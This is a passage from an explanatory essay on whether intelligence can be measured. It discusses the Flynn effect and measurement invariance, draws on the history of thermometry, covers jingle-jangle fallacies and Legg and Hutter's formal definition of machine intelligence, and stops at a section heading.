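Psychologists try to distinguish these possibilities by checking for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people who are equal on the construct have the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. If *X* is the score, *η* is the person's level of the construct and *G* is the group, the condition is:

E(*X* | *η*, *G*) = E(*X* | *η*)

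Once we know a person's ability, knowing their group should not change the score we expect. A stricter version requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores at each level of ability, not just the same average. For the Flynn effect, the groups are birth cohorts, such as people born in 1950 and people born in 1980.

With a factor model like Spearman's, we can write the expected score on one test as:

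expected score = intercept + loading × ability

Suppose ability is measured in standard deviations from the average of the older cohort, and a puzzle test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10. A person of average ability should score 50, and a person one standard deviation higher should score 60. Suppose schools then start using similar puzzles, so everyone in the younger cohort scores 4 points higher than an equally able person in the older one. The younger cohort's intercept is now 54. A psychologist who assumed that only ability could have changed would conclude that ability had risen by 0.4 standard deviations (4 / 10), when it hadn't risen.

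Correlations within each cohort would not reveal this, because adding 4 points to everyone's score changes neither the correlations nor the loading. For this reason, Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, criticize the widespread belief that equal loadings are enough. Researchers who don't also compare the intercepts may overlook bias. The same problem can arise between groups who take a test in the same year, as Wicherts and Dolan illustrated with the IQ scores of minorities.

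Researchers check the intercepts by comparing the gains on different tests. If only g has risen, scores on each test should rise in proportion to that test's loading. The table shows two invented sets of gains, in standard deviations, for tests with the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 from Spearman's model of the girl's test.

| Test | Gain if only g rose, by 0.50 | Uneven gain | Rise in g that would explain the uneven gain |
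|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Patterns | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Digits | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

No single rise in g can produce the uneven gains, so at least one test must now give different scores to people with the same g.

This check cannot always distinguish a rise in g from better test-taking. Suppose a generation only became better at taking tests, and this happened to add 0.40 to words, 0.35 to patterns and 0.30 to digits. The gains would look exactly like a rise in g and would pass the check.

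### What researchers found

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues ran the check on five data sets in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004). Three were Dutch, including scores on the Wechsler test for adults from 1967 and 1999, and the other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. They concluded that measurement invariance between cohorts was "untenable". Some of the subtests showed uniform bias, which is an advantage of the same size at every level of ability, like the extra 4 points on the puzzle test.

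The Norwegian army is an unusually good case because it has given the same test every year since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from the test's pattern puzzles, and the later decline mainly from its questions about words and numbers. They attributed neither trend to a change in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that other researchers have blamed the Norwegian decline partly on outdated words in the test and on people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic.

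Something similar happened in France, where scores fell on five Wechsler subtests. Gonthier and Grégoire found that about a quarter of the questions on these subtests had become harder for people of equal ability. A question about a once-famous person, for example, gets harder as people forget him, even if its wording stays the same. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had dropped, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers concluded that there is no evidence that intelligence has declined in France.

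Researchers have had some success in predicting where bias will appear. Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum proposed that people born later are better at seeing when different-looking things play the same role in a pattern. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that this idea helps predict which questions within a single series-completion test show the largest gains. This is better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the scores.

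The results are mixed. *To g or Not to g?* analyzed tests that 1,187 American children took between 1957 and 1999. When the researchers compared versions of the test, nonverbal subtests showed larger gains than their g loadings would predict, and verbal subtests showed smaller ones. But when they compared birth cohorts, verbal IQ rose slightly more than nonverbal IQ.

Some score changes also appear on tests that are measurement-invariant. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) used reasoning tasks with shapes that met this condition and found that German secondary students' performance fell by about 5 IQ points in a decade, so not every trend should be dismissed as a fault in the tests. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, which combines more than 3,000 changes in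 scores from 1909 to 2025, estimates changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. It also reports that a lack of invariance limits what we can conclude from these trends.

### Did people become more intelligent?

The studies give good reason to reject the simplest reading of the Flynn effect, that a 10-point rise in the average score is a 10-point rise in general intelligence, but they don't establish that general intelligence stayed the same. In the table of uneven gains, a psychologist who trusted only the word test would conclude that general intelligence rose by 0.13 standard deviations, while one who trusted only the patterns would conclude that it rose by 0.86. We can't tell from the scores alone which test to trust. If Gonthier and Grégoire are right, we should be especially wary of tests that depend on cultural knowledge, but the Norwegian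 gains were mostly on pattern puzzles, which depend on it much less.

A test may still work well within a generation even if it fails to compare people across generations. If everybody born in 1980 gets the same 4 extra points, their order does not change. So the Flynn effect is a strong argument against comparing the girl with her grandmother, but a weak one against comparing her with her classmates.

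How to interpret the failures also depends on whether general ability causes the scores or is an index computed from them. Borsboom and Wijsen point out that a question can be biased only if there is some true level of ability for it to misrepresent. Suppose a town opens a golf course, and the next generation does better in the golf section of Lippmann's athletic test but no better at anything else. If athletic ability is a common cause of performance in all the events, golf scores now exaggerate it, and the committee should correct for this or drop golf. If athletic ability is just the total score, the town has become more athletic, even though all the improvement was in golf.

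On the second view, the Norwegian men who got better at pattern puzzles did become more intelligent in one respect, and those who later got worse with words and numbers became less intelligent in another. Whether they gained overall would depend on how much weight psychologists gave each ability.

### Detecting a failure without a definition

Pfungst could test whether the horse was adding without defining arithmetic, because he only had to assume that a horse that can add doesn't need to see someone who knows the answer. Intelligence testers can often rely on similar assumptions. People with very different ideas of intelligence can agree that a score should not depend on which psychologist gives the test, or on whether the questions are on paper or a screen. But testers first have to suspect which cue might be affecting the results.

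Retesting can reveal part of the problem with choosing the highest scorers. If the test's reliability is 0.90, children who scored 145 should average about 140 on a second version, and the drop shows how much luck raised their first scores. Their average intelligence is 127, but retesting doesn't reveal the remaining gap of about 13 points, because whatever else affects test scores will help the same children again. We cannot estimate that effect without some independent evidence about their intelligence.

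An experimenter can measure the effect of coaching by coaching half the children and comparing their scores with everyone else's. To decide whether the gain counts against the test, the experimenter also needs an idea of what else should have improved. Burt and Thurstone, for example, would probably have disagreed about a gain from coaching in persistence.

To test for invariance between generations, researchers need a statistical model of how ability produces the scores, but not a definition of ability. Such a model is enough to detect uneven gains like those in Norway. If the gains had been proportional to the loadings, researchers would have had to look outside the tests, perhaps at how well each generation learned new jobs or managed its money, and decide how much of that performance depended on intelligence.

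## How was temperature measured before anyone knew what it was?

Psychologists who want to know whether a rise in test scores was a rise in intelligence have no better measure to check the tests against. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. By the 1840s they had very good thermometers, although they still disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. This gives some psychologists hope that they can also measure intelligence before they understand what it is.

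### Reading temperature from a column of liquid

A mercury thermometer directly shows only the length of a column of mercury. To turn that length into a temperature, a maker can mark where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water, call these points 0 and 100, and divide the space between them into 100 equal parts. The readings will be right only if mercury expands by the same amount with every degree. Checking this by warming the mercury to 10 degrees, then 20, then 30, and measuring each rise would require another thermometer, whose liquid would need the same check.

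Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, called this the problem of nomic measurement in a 2004 book. ("Nomic" means "having to do with laws".) NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general terms. We want to know a quantity *X* that we can't observe, so we infer it from a quantity *Y* that we can. For this we need the law that connects them:

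*X* = *f*(*Y*)

To find *f* by experiment, we would have to compare values of *Y* with values of *X*, but we have no values of *X* until we know *f*. For the thermometer, *Y* is the height of the mercury and *X* is the temperature. For the girl's test, *Y* is her 31 correct answers and *X* is her intelligence.

### From touch to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch, which is easy to fool. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of liquid with no numbers on it, shows a single level for the whole basin. People had come to trust thermoscopes because the liquid usually rose when things felt hotter, but this consistency gave them a reason to trust the thermoscope over their hands. According to NYU's notes, Chang calls this the principle of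 respect. A new standard has to agree with the old one in most cases but can overrule it in some.

A thermoscope can show that one thing is hotter than another, but not by how much. Assigning numbers to temperature requires fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman kept his own standards. The fixed points people tried included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope is enough to reveal a bad fixed point. If its liquid stops at the same mark whenever ice melts, but at different marks when butter melts, the melting point of butter probably varies.

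Even the boiling point of water was less steady than it seemed. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, suspected that dissolved air made water boil at too low a temperature. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the airless water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish's practical solution was to expose the thermometer only to the steam, which stayed at a much steadier temperature. In the 1880s John Aitken showed that the steam was steadier only because ordinary air contains dust on which steam can condense, so experimenters had unknowingly relied on dust for a century.

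### Thermometers that disagreed

Two fixed points let makers put numbers on a scale. But thermometers containing different liquids gave the same reading only at the fixed points, where makers had calibrated them to match. NYU's notes give these readings in °C, and each row shows three thermometers at the same temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
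| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three liquids give the same order for these temperatures but different gaps between them. On the mercury thermometer, the rise from the second row to the third equals the rise from the third to the fourth. On the water thermometer, the first rise is 21 degrees and the second is 31.

De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of boiling and ice-cold water. His scale ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, so he reasoned that the mixture must be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Because mercury came closest, De Luc concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton thought that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc supposed, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they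 were cooler. To settle this, someone would have had to compare the heat needed to warm water from 10 to 11 degrees with the heat needed from 70 to 71, using a thermometer already known to be right.

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test and published his results in 1847. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another, assuming only that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities differed by no more than 0.3 degrees, even at about 340°C.

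Regnault chose the air thermometer, but Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown only that it was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was right. Two thermometers stuck at 50 would agree perfectly without measuring temperature. Regnault's test is much like correlating two equivalent versions of an intelligence test, where agreement doesn't prove that either version measures intelligence.

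### Kelvin's scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and passes the rest to something cold. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses.

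Kelvin proposed a first scale on this basis in 1848 and a better one in 1854. On the second scale, if an ideal engine takes in heat *Q*<sub>1</sub> at temperature *T*<sub>1</sub> and gives out heat *Q*<sub>2</sub> at temperature *T*<sub>2</sub>, then:

*T*<sub>1</sub> / *T*<sub>2</sub> = *Q*<sub>1</sub> / *Q*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the engine takes in 400 units of heat from hot oil and passes 300 units to cool water. The oil's temperature is then four-thirds of the water's. If the water is at 300 degrees on Kelvin's scale (about 27°C), the oil is at 400 (about 127°C).

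Nobody can build an ideal engine, because every real one loses energy to friction. But Kelvin could show that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would follow his scale exactly, so he only needed to know how far real gases depart from the ideal. He and James Joule forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, while a real one generally cools slightly. They used the amount of cooling to calculate the air thermometer's error. NYU's notes reproduce their corrections, which are tiny. The air thermometer read 0.41 degrees too low at 300°C, and at most about 0.04 degrees too high between 0 and 100°C. Regnault had chosen air for its consistency, and these corrections showed that it also closely matched Kelvin's scale.

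### Using a standard to correct itself

Kelvin and Joule's method looks circular, because they used ordinary thermometers to find the errors in ordinary thermometers. Chang answers this objection with "epistemic iteration", in which scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He compares this to examining his scratched glasses while wearing them, when he can see the scratches because the glasses still work fairly well.

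Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier's treatment of gases shows how this can work in numbers. For a gas with pressure *p* and volume *v*, they wrote:

*pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*

Here *R* is a constant, *T* is the temperature on Kelvin's scale, and *φ* is the gas's small departure from the ideal. Estimating *φ* requires *T*, the quantity we are trying to find. We can start with the uncorrected reading of an air thermometer, use it to estimate *φ*, calculate a better *T*, and repeat. At room temperature, *φ* is about 0.001 and is inversely proportional to the cube of *T*, so an error of one degree in the starting temperature changes the corrected one by only about 0.003 degrees. Another round reduces the error to about 0.00001 degrees.

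The circularity is harmless here because each round of correction shrinks the error. If *φ* had been large and had changed steeply with temperature, each round could have taken physicists further from the answer. Chang adds that researchers have to check both that the corrections shrink for each gas and that different gases lead to the same scale.

### Binet's scale and the teachers

Cronbach and Meehl had used the thermometer to defend psychological tests half a century before Chang's book, as an example of what they called the "bootstraps" effect. At first, they wrote, the only reason to connect mercury with heat was that it tended to expand when things felt hotter. But different observers agreed on the readings, and the readings made other phenomena look more regular. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, although they might not have felt equally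 hot to everyone. Finally, the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, accounted for the expansion of mercury. By then no one would have rejected a thermometer because its reading didn't match how hot something felt.

Binet's scale likewise came to be trusted over the teachers whose judgments had first supported it, but Cronbach and Meehl did not go through the rest of the list for it. The best argument for trusting the scale more is that teachers often disagree among themselves. The judgments of Spearman's three judges of village children correlated at only 0.55, while equivalent versions of a good intelligence test correlate at about 0.90. But that shows only that the test is more consistent. We also need to explain why the test and the teachers disagree, as we can explain why lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. If a child with an IQ of 135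 seems stupid to his teachers but turns out to be shy, or does well under a new teacher, that supports the test. If psychologists investigate many such children and rarely find anything that misled the teachers, they should start to suspect the test.

### How far the comparison holds

Very different kinds of thermometers give similar readings. In the nineteenth century, Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces electricity when its two ends are at different temperatures. The results were all close to −40°C. None of these methods had a secure foundation, but they could go wrong in different ways. Very different kinds of intelligence tests, such as vocabulary and reaction time, also agree, but much more weakly.

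Some of the closer agreement between tests comes from how psychologists made them. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, reports that Terman and Maud Merrill judged their 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet partly by how well it matched the original. David Wechsler, whose tests became the main alternative, saw that this was circular. He also asked how school progress could be evidence for a test meant to improve on teachers' assessments, but he used the same kinds of evidence for his own scale.

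Psychologists also have no fixed reference point like the melting point of ice. An IQ of 100 is the average of a group, so when average performance rises, as Flynn found it had, the same score represents a better performance.

Temperature and intelligence differ most in the laws that connect each measure with other things. Physicists could write equations relating temperature to the pressure of a gas or the work of an engine. Psychologists mostly have correlations, which vary with the job, the group and the decade. Akbay thinks even these correlations are weak support, because school examinations resemble intelligence tests. That objection is fair for examinations, but it doesn't apply to lifespan, which intelligence scores also predict.

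Without such laws, it is hard to find equal units. Terman and Merrill admitted in 1937 that their only way to get them was to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve. Under this assumption, a child who does better than 84 percent of others is one standard deviation above average in intelligence. Checking the assumption would require a scale that already had equal units. Terman and Merrill compared their position to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". Cronbach and Meehl used the image more hopefully nearly two decades later. This is the problem of nomic measurement again, with the bell curve assumed instead of the even expansion of mercury. A further question is whether ability comes in amounts at all, which Michell doubts.

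Physicists could also experiment on temperature more easily. Anyone can put a flame under a flask and be confident that the water is getting hotter, without knowing by how many degrees. An extra year of schooling raises IQ, but it also teaches some of what the tests cover, so it is much less clear what has changed. But De Luc's mixtures were also open to several interpretations. Regnault got around this by changing things that should not affect the temperature, such as the type of glass. Psychologists can do the same by giving a test on paper and then on a computer, but this can only reveal faults in the test.

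*Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) states that several observers can look at one column of mercury, whereas only the person who has a feeling can report it. This is a serious problem for anxiety questionnaires but matters less for intelligence tests, because any examiner can see whether a test-taker completed a pattern correctly.

Intelligence research also lacks an agreed theory of the underlying process, as the general factor, g, still has several rival explanations. But physicists had good thermometers before most of them accepted the kinetic theory, and Kelvin defined his scale without mentioning molecules. The lack of an agreed theory would therefore be less worrying if intelligence tests had stronger support from laws and experiments.

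### Has intelligence testing stood still?

Akbay argues that psychologists have repeated the cycle without reducing the errors, and calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". Over a century, the tests have become more reliable and less biased, but the content and format of the two best-known families, the Stanford-Binet and the Wechsler tests, have changed little. If psychologists had learned much about intelligence in that time, we might expect their tests to have changed more.

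One of Wechsler's improvements shows what Akbay means. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. By that formula, a child who stayed exactly two standard deviations below average would have had an IQ of 76 at age 6, 81 at age 10 and 84 at age 14, even though the child's standing among peers hadn't changed. Wechsler fixed this by basing IQ on standard deviations from the average of the person's own age group. Psychologists had found the fault by using the scale, much as Chang would expect. The fix made the scale better at ranking people, but it didn't explain why they differ.

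Akbay partly blames the tests' usefulness. Schools, employers and the army wanted to sort people, and the tests did this well enough to sell. Terman boasted in 1924 that the tests had "brought psychology down from the clouds". Thermometer makers could also sell instruments without a theory of heat, but physicists with no commercial interest in thermometers cared about heat too.

Brain studies could in principle provide the outside check that intelligence tests lack. In 1988 Richard Haier scanned people while they solved pattern puzzles and found less brain activity in those who scored higher, which suggested that intelligent brains work more efficiently. Later studies complicated this idea by finding that, on harder tasks, people with high IQs showed more activity in the networks the task required. Akbay objects that researchers judge brain measures by how well they correlate with g, so when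 the two disagree, they fault the brain measure and never the test. With Kelvin's scale, in contrast, physicists could show that an air thermometer was 0.41 degrees off.

The charge seems mostly right about twentieth-century test makers. Its weakest part is the point about the unchanging format, since a mercury thermometer from 1950 also looks much like one from 1750. But by 1950 physicists could explain why it worked and where it would fail. The charge is less fair to recent research, because mutualism and process overlap theory are attempts to explain the scores and make predictions that could turn out wrong. Akbay does not think the field is beyond saving, and expects brain research to help if it stops treating test scores as the final authority.

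### A long-term bet

Defenders of measurement in psychology can reply that Akbay is impatient. About 250 years passed between the first thermoscopes and Kelvin's second scale, and Binet's test is only about 120 years old. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, gives a more careful version of this reply, although to Michell rather than Akbay. He suggests treating the claim that an attribute is a quantity as a long-term bet. Researchers assume it provisionally, build theories and instruments around it, and see whether these start to make accurate predictions. But the bet is reasonable only if researchers are doing this work, and he thinks most are not.

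He prefers the comparison with earthquakes, which are complicated, varied and impossible to produce in a laboratory. Early scales graded an earthquake by a mixture of effects, such as whether people panicked, plaster fell or the ground cracked. In 1935 Charles Richter instead defined an earthquake's magnitude by how far it moved the needle of a particular kind of seismometer, after correcting for distance. He used only earthquakes in Southern California, so that the type of ground and other influences would be roughly the same.

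Richter's definition could fail, because it only worked if stations in different places assigned the same earthquake the same magnitude. If one earthquake moved the needle ten times as far as another at 100 kilometers, it also had to move it ten times as far at 300 kilometers. When Richter and Beno Gutenberg extended the scale to other regions, they ran into problems from which seismologists learned about the depth of earthquakes and the structure of the Earth, and which led to better scales.

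Of the examples from psychology that Larroulet Philippi describes, the closest is the Lexile program, which measures reading ability. Its researchers specified in advance how to determine a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. This allows tests like Richter's. A student should get the same ability score from easy texts as from hard ones, and the ratio between two students' odds of answering correctly should be the same on both. If one student answers 80 percent of easy questions correctly and another 50 percent, their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of four. On questions so hard that the second student gets 20 percent right, the first should get 50 percent.

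Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the Lexile program has succeeded, and he calls such programs exceptional. To apply the same approach to the girl's pattern puzzles, psychologists would have to say in advance what makes one pattern harder than another, perhaps the number of rules it combines, and then check whether children's answers fit.

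## What can be done while the concept is still immature?

Larroulet Philippi's long-term bet could take decades to succeed, and the girl's school has to choose a class for her this year. Psychologists need the word "intelligence" before they understand what it refers to, just as physicists needed "temperature" before Kelvin. But they have some choice about how to use it. They can define intelligence exactly or leave its nature to later research. They can also split it into several concepts, make weaker claims about it, or give the word a different meaning for each purpose.

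### What makes a concept immature

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a concept like anxiety stays vague until we know its laws, and that some concepts are vaguer than others. At the time, they wrote, the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino, and numerical ability had more than "the second space factor", one of several spatial abilities that psychologists had extracted from test scores. A psychologist who claimed to measure that factor had very little to check the claim against.

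Intelligence is an odd case by this standard. Researchers have correlated it with almost everything but have found few stable laws about it.

Disputed cases are another sign of immaturity, although mature concepts have them too. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they know why the case is difficult. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they need a host's cells to reproduce. When Burt and Thurstone disagree about a child who does well through persistence, it is much less clear what else they would need to find out to settle it.

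People may also mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that someone who rejects the test maker's theory has to validate the test himself. If the girl's school counts planning as part of intelligence and the publisher of her test does not, the publisher's studies may not show whether the test measures what the school means by intelligence. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* attributes such problems to psychologists taking their constructs from everyday language, whereas natural scientists use clearly defined technical concepts. Physicists do use such concepts today, but the concept of temperature also began with an everyday word, "hot".

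Researchers can learn from a concept even while it is vague. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who takes intelligence to be skill with words, then has to revise this view when a block puzzle explained in mime loads on the same factor as his verbal tasks. Summing up the tasks as "skill with words" meant making a guess, which could be wrong, about tests he had not tried. If he had only listed the tasks that correlated, he would have avoided the mistake, but he would have had no reason to expect anything about the block puzzle.

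### Names that mislead

*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) describes two errors that people make when concepts are loosely defined. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is to assume that they measure different things because their names differ.

"Emotional intelligence" illustrates the jingle fallacy. Some tests of it, called ability tests, set problems with better and worse answers, such as identifying the emotion in a face. Others, called mixed measures, ask people to describe themselves and cover personality as well as emotional skill. *An Evaluation of Construct Validity*, which combined the results of many studies, found that mixed measures correlate at 0.71 with one another but at only 0.14 with ability tests. If an employer picked the top tenth of applicants on one kind of test,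 and scores followed bell curves, only about 15 percent of those applicants would also be in the top tenth on the other kind, compared with 10 percent if the tests were unrelated.

Grit illustrates the jangle fallacy. Psychologists presented it as a trait of perseverance and lasting interest, distinct from conscientiousness, which they had studied for decades. But someone who agrees with "I finish whatever I begin" could be reporting either trait. *Much ado about grit* (2016) combined 88 samples, totaling 66,807 people, and found that grit and conscientiousness correlate at about 0.84 after correction for measurement error, which means they share about 70 percent of their variance. Grit may add something to conscientiousness, but less than we would expect from a distinct trait.

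Truman Kelley, who named the jangle fallacy in 1927, was worried about the concept of intelligence because tests of "intelligence" overlapped so much with tests of school "achievement." If the girl does well on vocabulary tests given by both her psychologist and her school, the school may think it has two separate reasons to move her up, when both tests mostly measured the same skill.

There are many opportunities for both errors. Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's database of tests. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* found 15 different tests there called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists currently pay more attention to the jangle fallacy, partly because their usual statistics are good at detecting overlap. They risk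 merging constructs that are different.

### Stipulate an exact definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. In one of his examples, people once called whales fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them because it allowed more generalizations about the animals that remained. Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful, reasonably simple and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

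Legg and Hutter did this with their phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They imagined an agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment with this reward limit that a computer could simulate.

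Legg and Hutter favored simple environments because we normally consider it intelligent to expect simple patterns. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

We can see how the measure works by pretending there are only two environments. Both are games of 100 rounds with two buttons, and each correct press earns 0.01. In the left game, the left button is always correct. In the alternating game, left is correct in odd rounds and right in even ones. Suppose the shortest program for the left game is 2 bits long and the shortest for the alternating game is 4. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that always presses left earns 1.00 in the left game and 0.50 in the alternating game, so it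 scores (1/4 × 1.00) + (1/16 × 0.50), or about 0.281.

| Agent | Left game | Alternating game | Score if the left game is simpler | Score if the alternating game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Always alternates | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Loses five rounds finding out what pays | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The agent that learns does best, as we would hope. But the order of the other two depends on which game has the shorter program, and that depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for alternating could give the alternating game the shorter program. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a "reference machine" to run the programs.

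Nobody can calculate the real measure, because it covers infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. We might find a 50-bit program that generates an environment, but to be sure it is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were defining intelligence and thought that practical tests could approximate the definition later.

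Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. They used a slightly more general way of setting the weights. In one of their examples, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. They also proved that with some reference machines, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

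Legg and Hutter's formula is sensitive to the choice of machine. Changing the machine alters the lengths of the shortest programs by no more than a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians can often ignore, but in this formula a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, which seems fair, but they could not find a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Even with a sensible machine, the formula may give too much weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

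Gignac and Szodorai's definition is less exact, but testers can use it. Their general definition is the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and in their operational version the goal is to complete a novel, standardized task. The person should never have met this kind of task before, everyone should get the same instructions, and there should be wide agreement about which answers are correct. They criticize Legg and Hutter for not requiring that goals be novel. In the button games, for example, an agent whose programmer had built in the answers to both games would score 0.313, more than the agent that had to learn. Leike and Hutter proved that a lookup table of early moves can come as close as we like to the top score, which weakens a reply Legg and Hutter could make, that nobody can build in the answers to infinitely many environments. Anyone whom Block persuaded that a lookup machine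 is stupid should therefore reject Legg and Hutter's measure.

Gignac and Szodorai's term "novel" is itself vague. They give a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "ambiguous" as an example of objective scoring. A child who has never seen the word can do little but guess, so it is unclear in what sense the task should be new to her.

An exact definition lets people work out its consequences, including the unwelcome ones, and Leike and Hutter could not have proved anything about a vague one. But an exact definition can also settle a question too early, when research should answer it. If the investigator with the verbal tasks had defined intelligence as skill with words, the block puzzle would not have changed his mind. He would have concluded that it measured something else that correlates with intelligence.

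### Point to examples and investigate

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can talk about a kind of thing without being able to define it. Someone in 1700 could point to a glass of water and use "water" for whatever has the same nature as the stuff in the glass. He was talking about H<sub>2</sub>O, though he didn't know it. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical makeup. He held that this liquid would not be water, even in 1700, when no one could have told the two apart.

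Psychologists could likewise point to clear cases of intelligent behavior, such as learning algebra quickly or solving an unfamiliar puzzle, and use research to find out what they have in common. The advantage is that people with different definitions can still argue about the same thing. Every current definition of intelligence could then be wrong, just as people were once wrong to think that water was an element.

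This works only if the examples share a nature. Putnam pointed out that people use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so using one word for a group of things does not guarantee that they share a nature.

*What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (Serpico, 2018) asks whether intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone uses it. The strictest view, called essentialism in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025), identifies a kind by a small set of necessary and sufficient properties, as atomic number identifies gold. This view suits living things badly, since, as Serpico notes, we would still call an animal a tiger if it had no stripes, no claws and only three legs. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism usually keeps together. For intelligence,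 the properties might be success at various mental tasks, and the mechanism would be g.

Serpico concludes that this theory of intelligence depends on whether g is a real mechanism, which correlations among tests can't settle, and that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind. He observes that two people may have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as a head injury and poor schooling, and may have different strengths. He compares intelligence to an animal's speed in escaping predators. We can rank animals by it, but a geneticist would do better to look for genes that affect specific traits contributing to speed than for a gene for escaping.

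Low IQ can have different causes, but that alone doesn't show that we can't pick out intelligence by pointing to examples. A gas can become hot through heating or compression, and it has a temperature either way. Kripke used heat as one of his examples, so his approach is not limited to substances and species. Whether it works for intelligence depends on whether the different causes of a low IQ all act through one thing that then affects performance on every test. This is the same question as in the dispute about g, so pointing to examples doesn't let us avoid it.

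The choice of examples also matters, because psychologists who pick mostly school tasks may discover the nature of doing well at school rather than of intelligence. Even if they choose well, finding an answer may take a long time, and until then the girl's school can't use it to place her in a class.

### Split the concept

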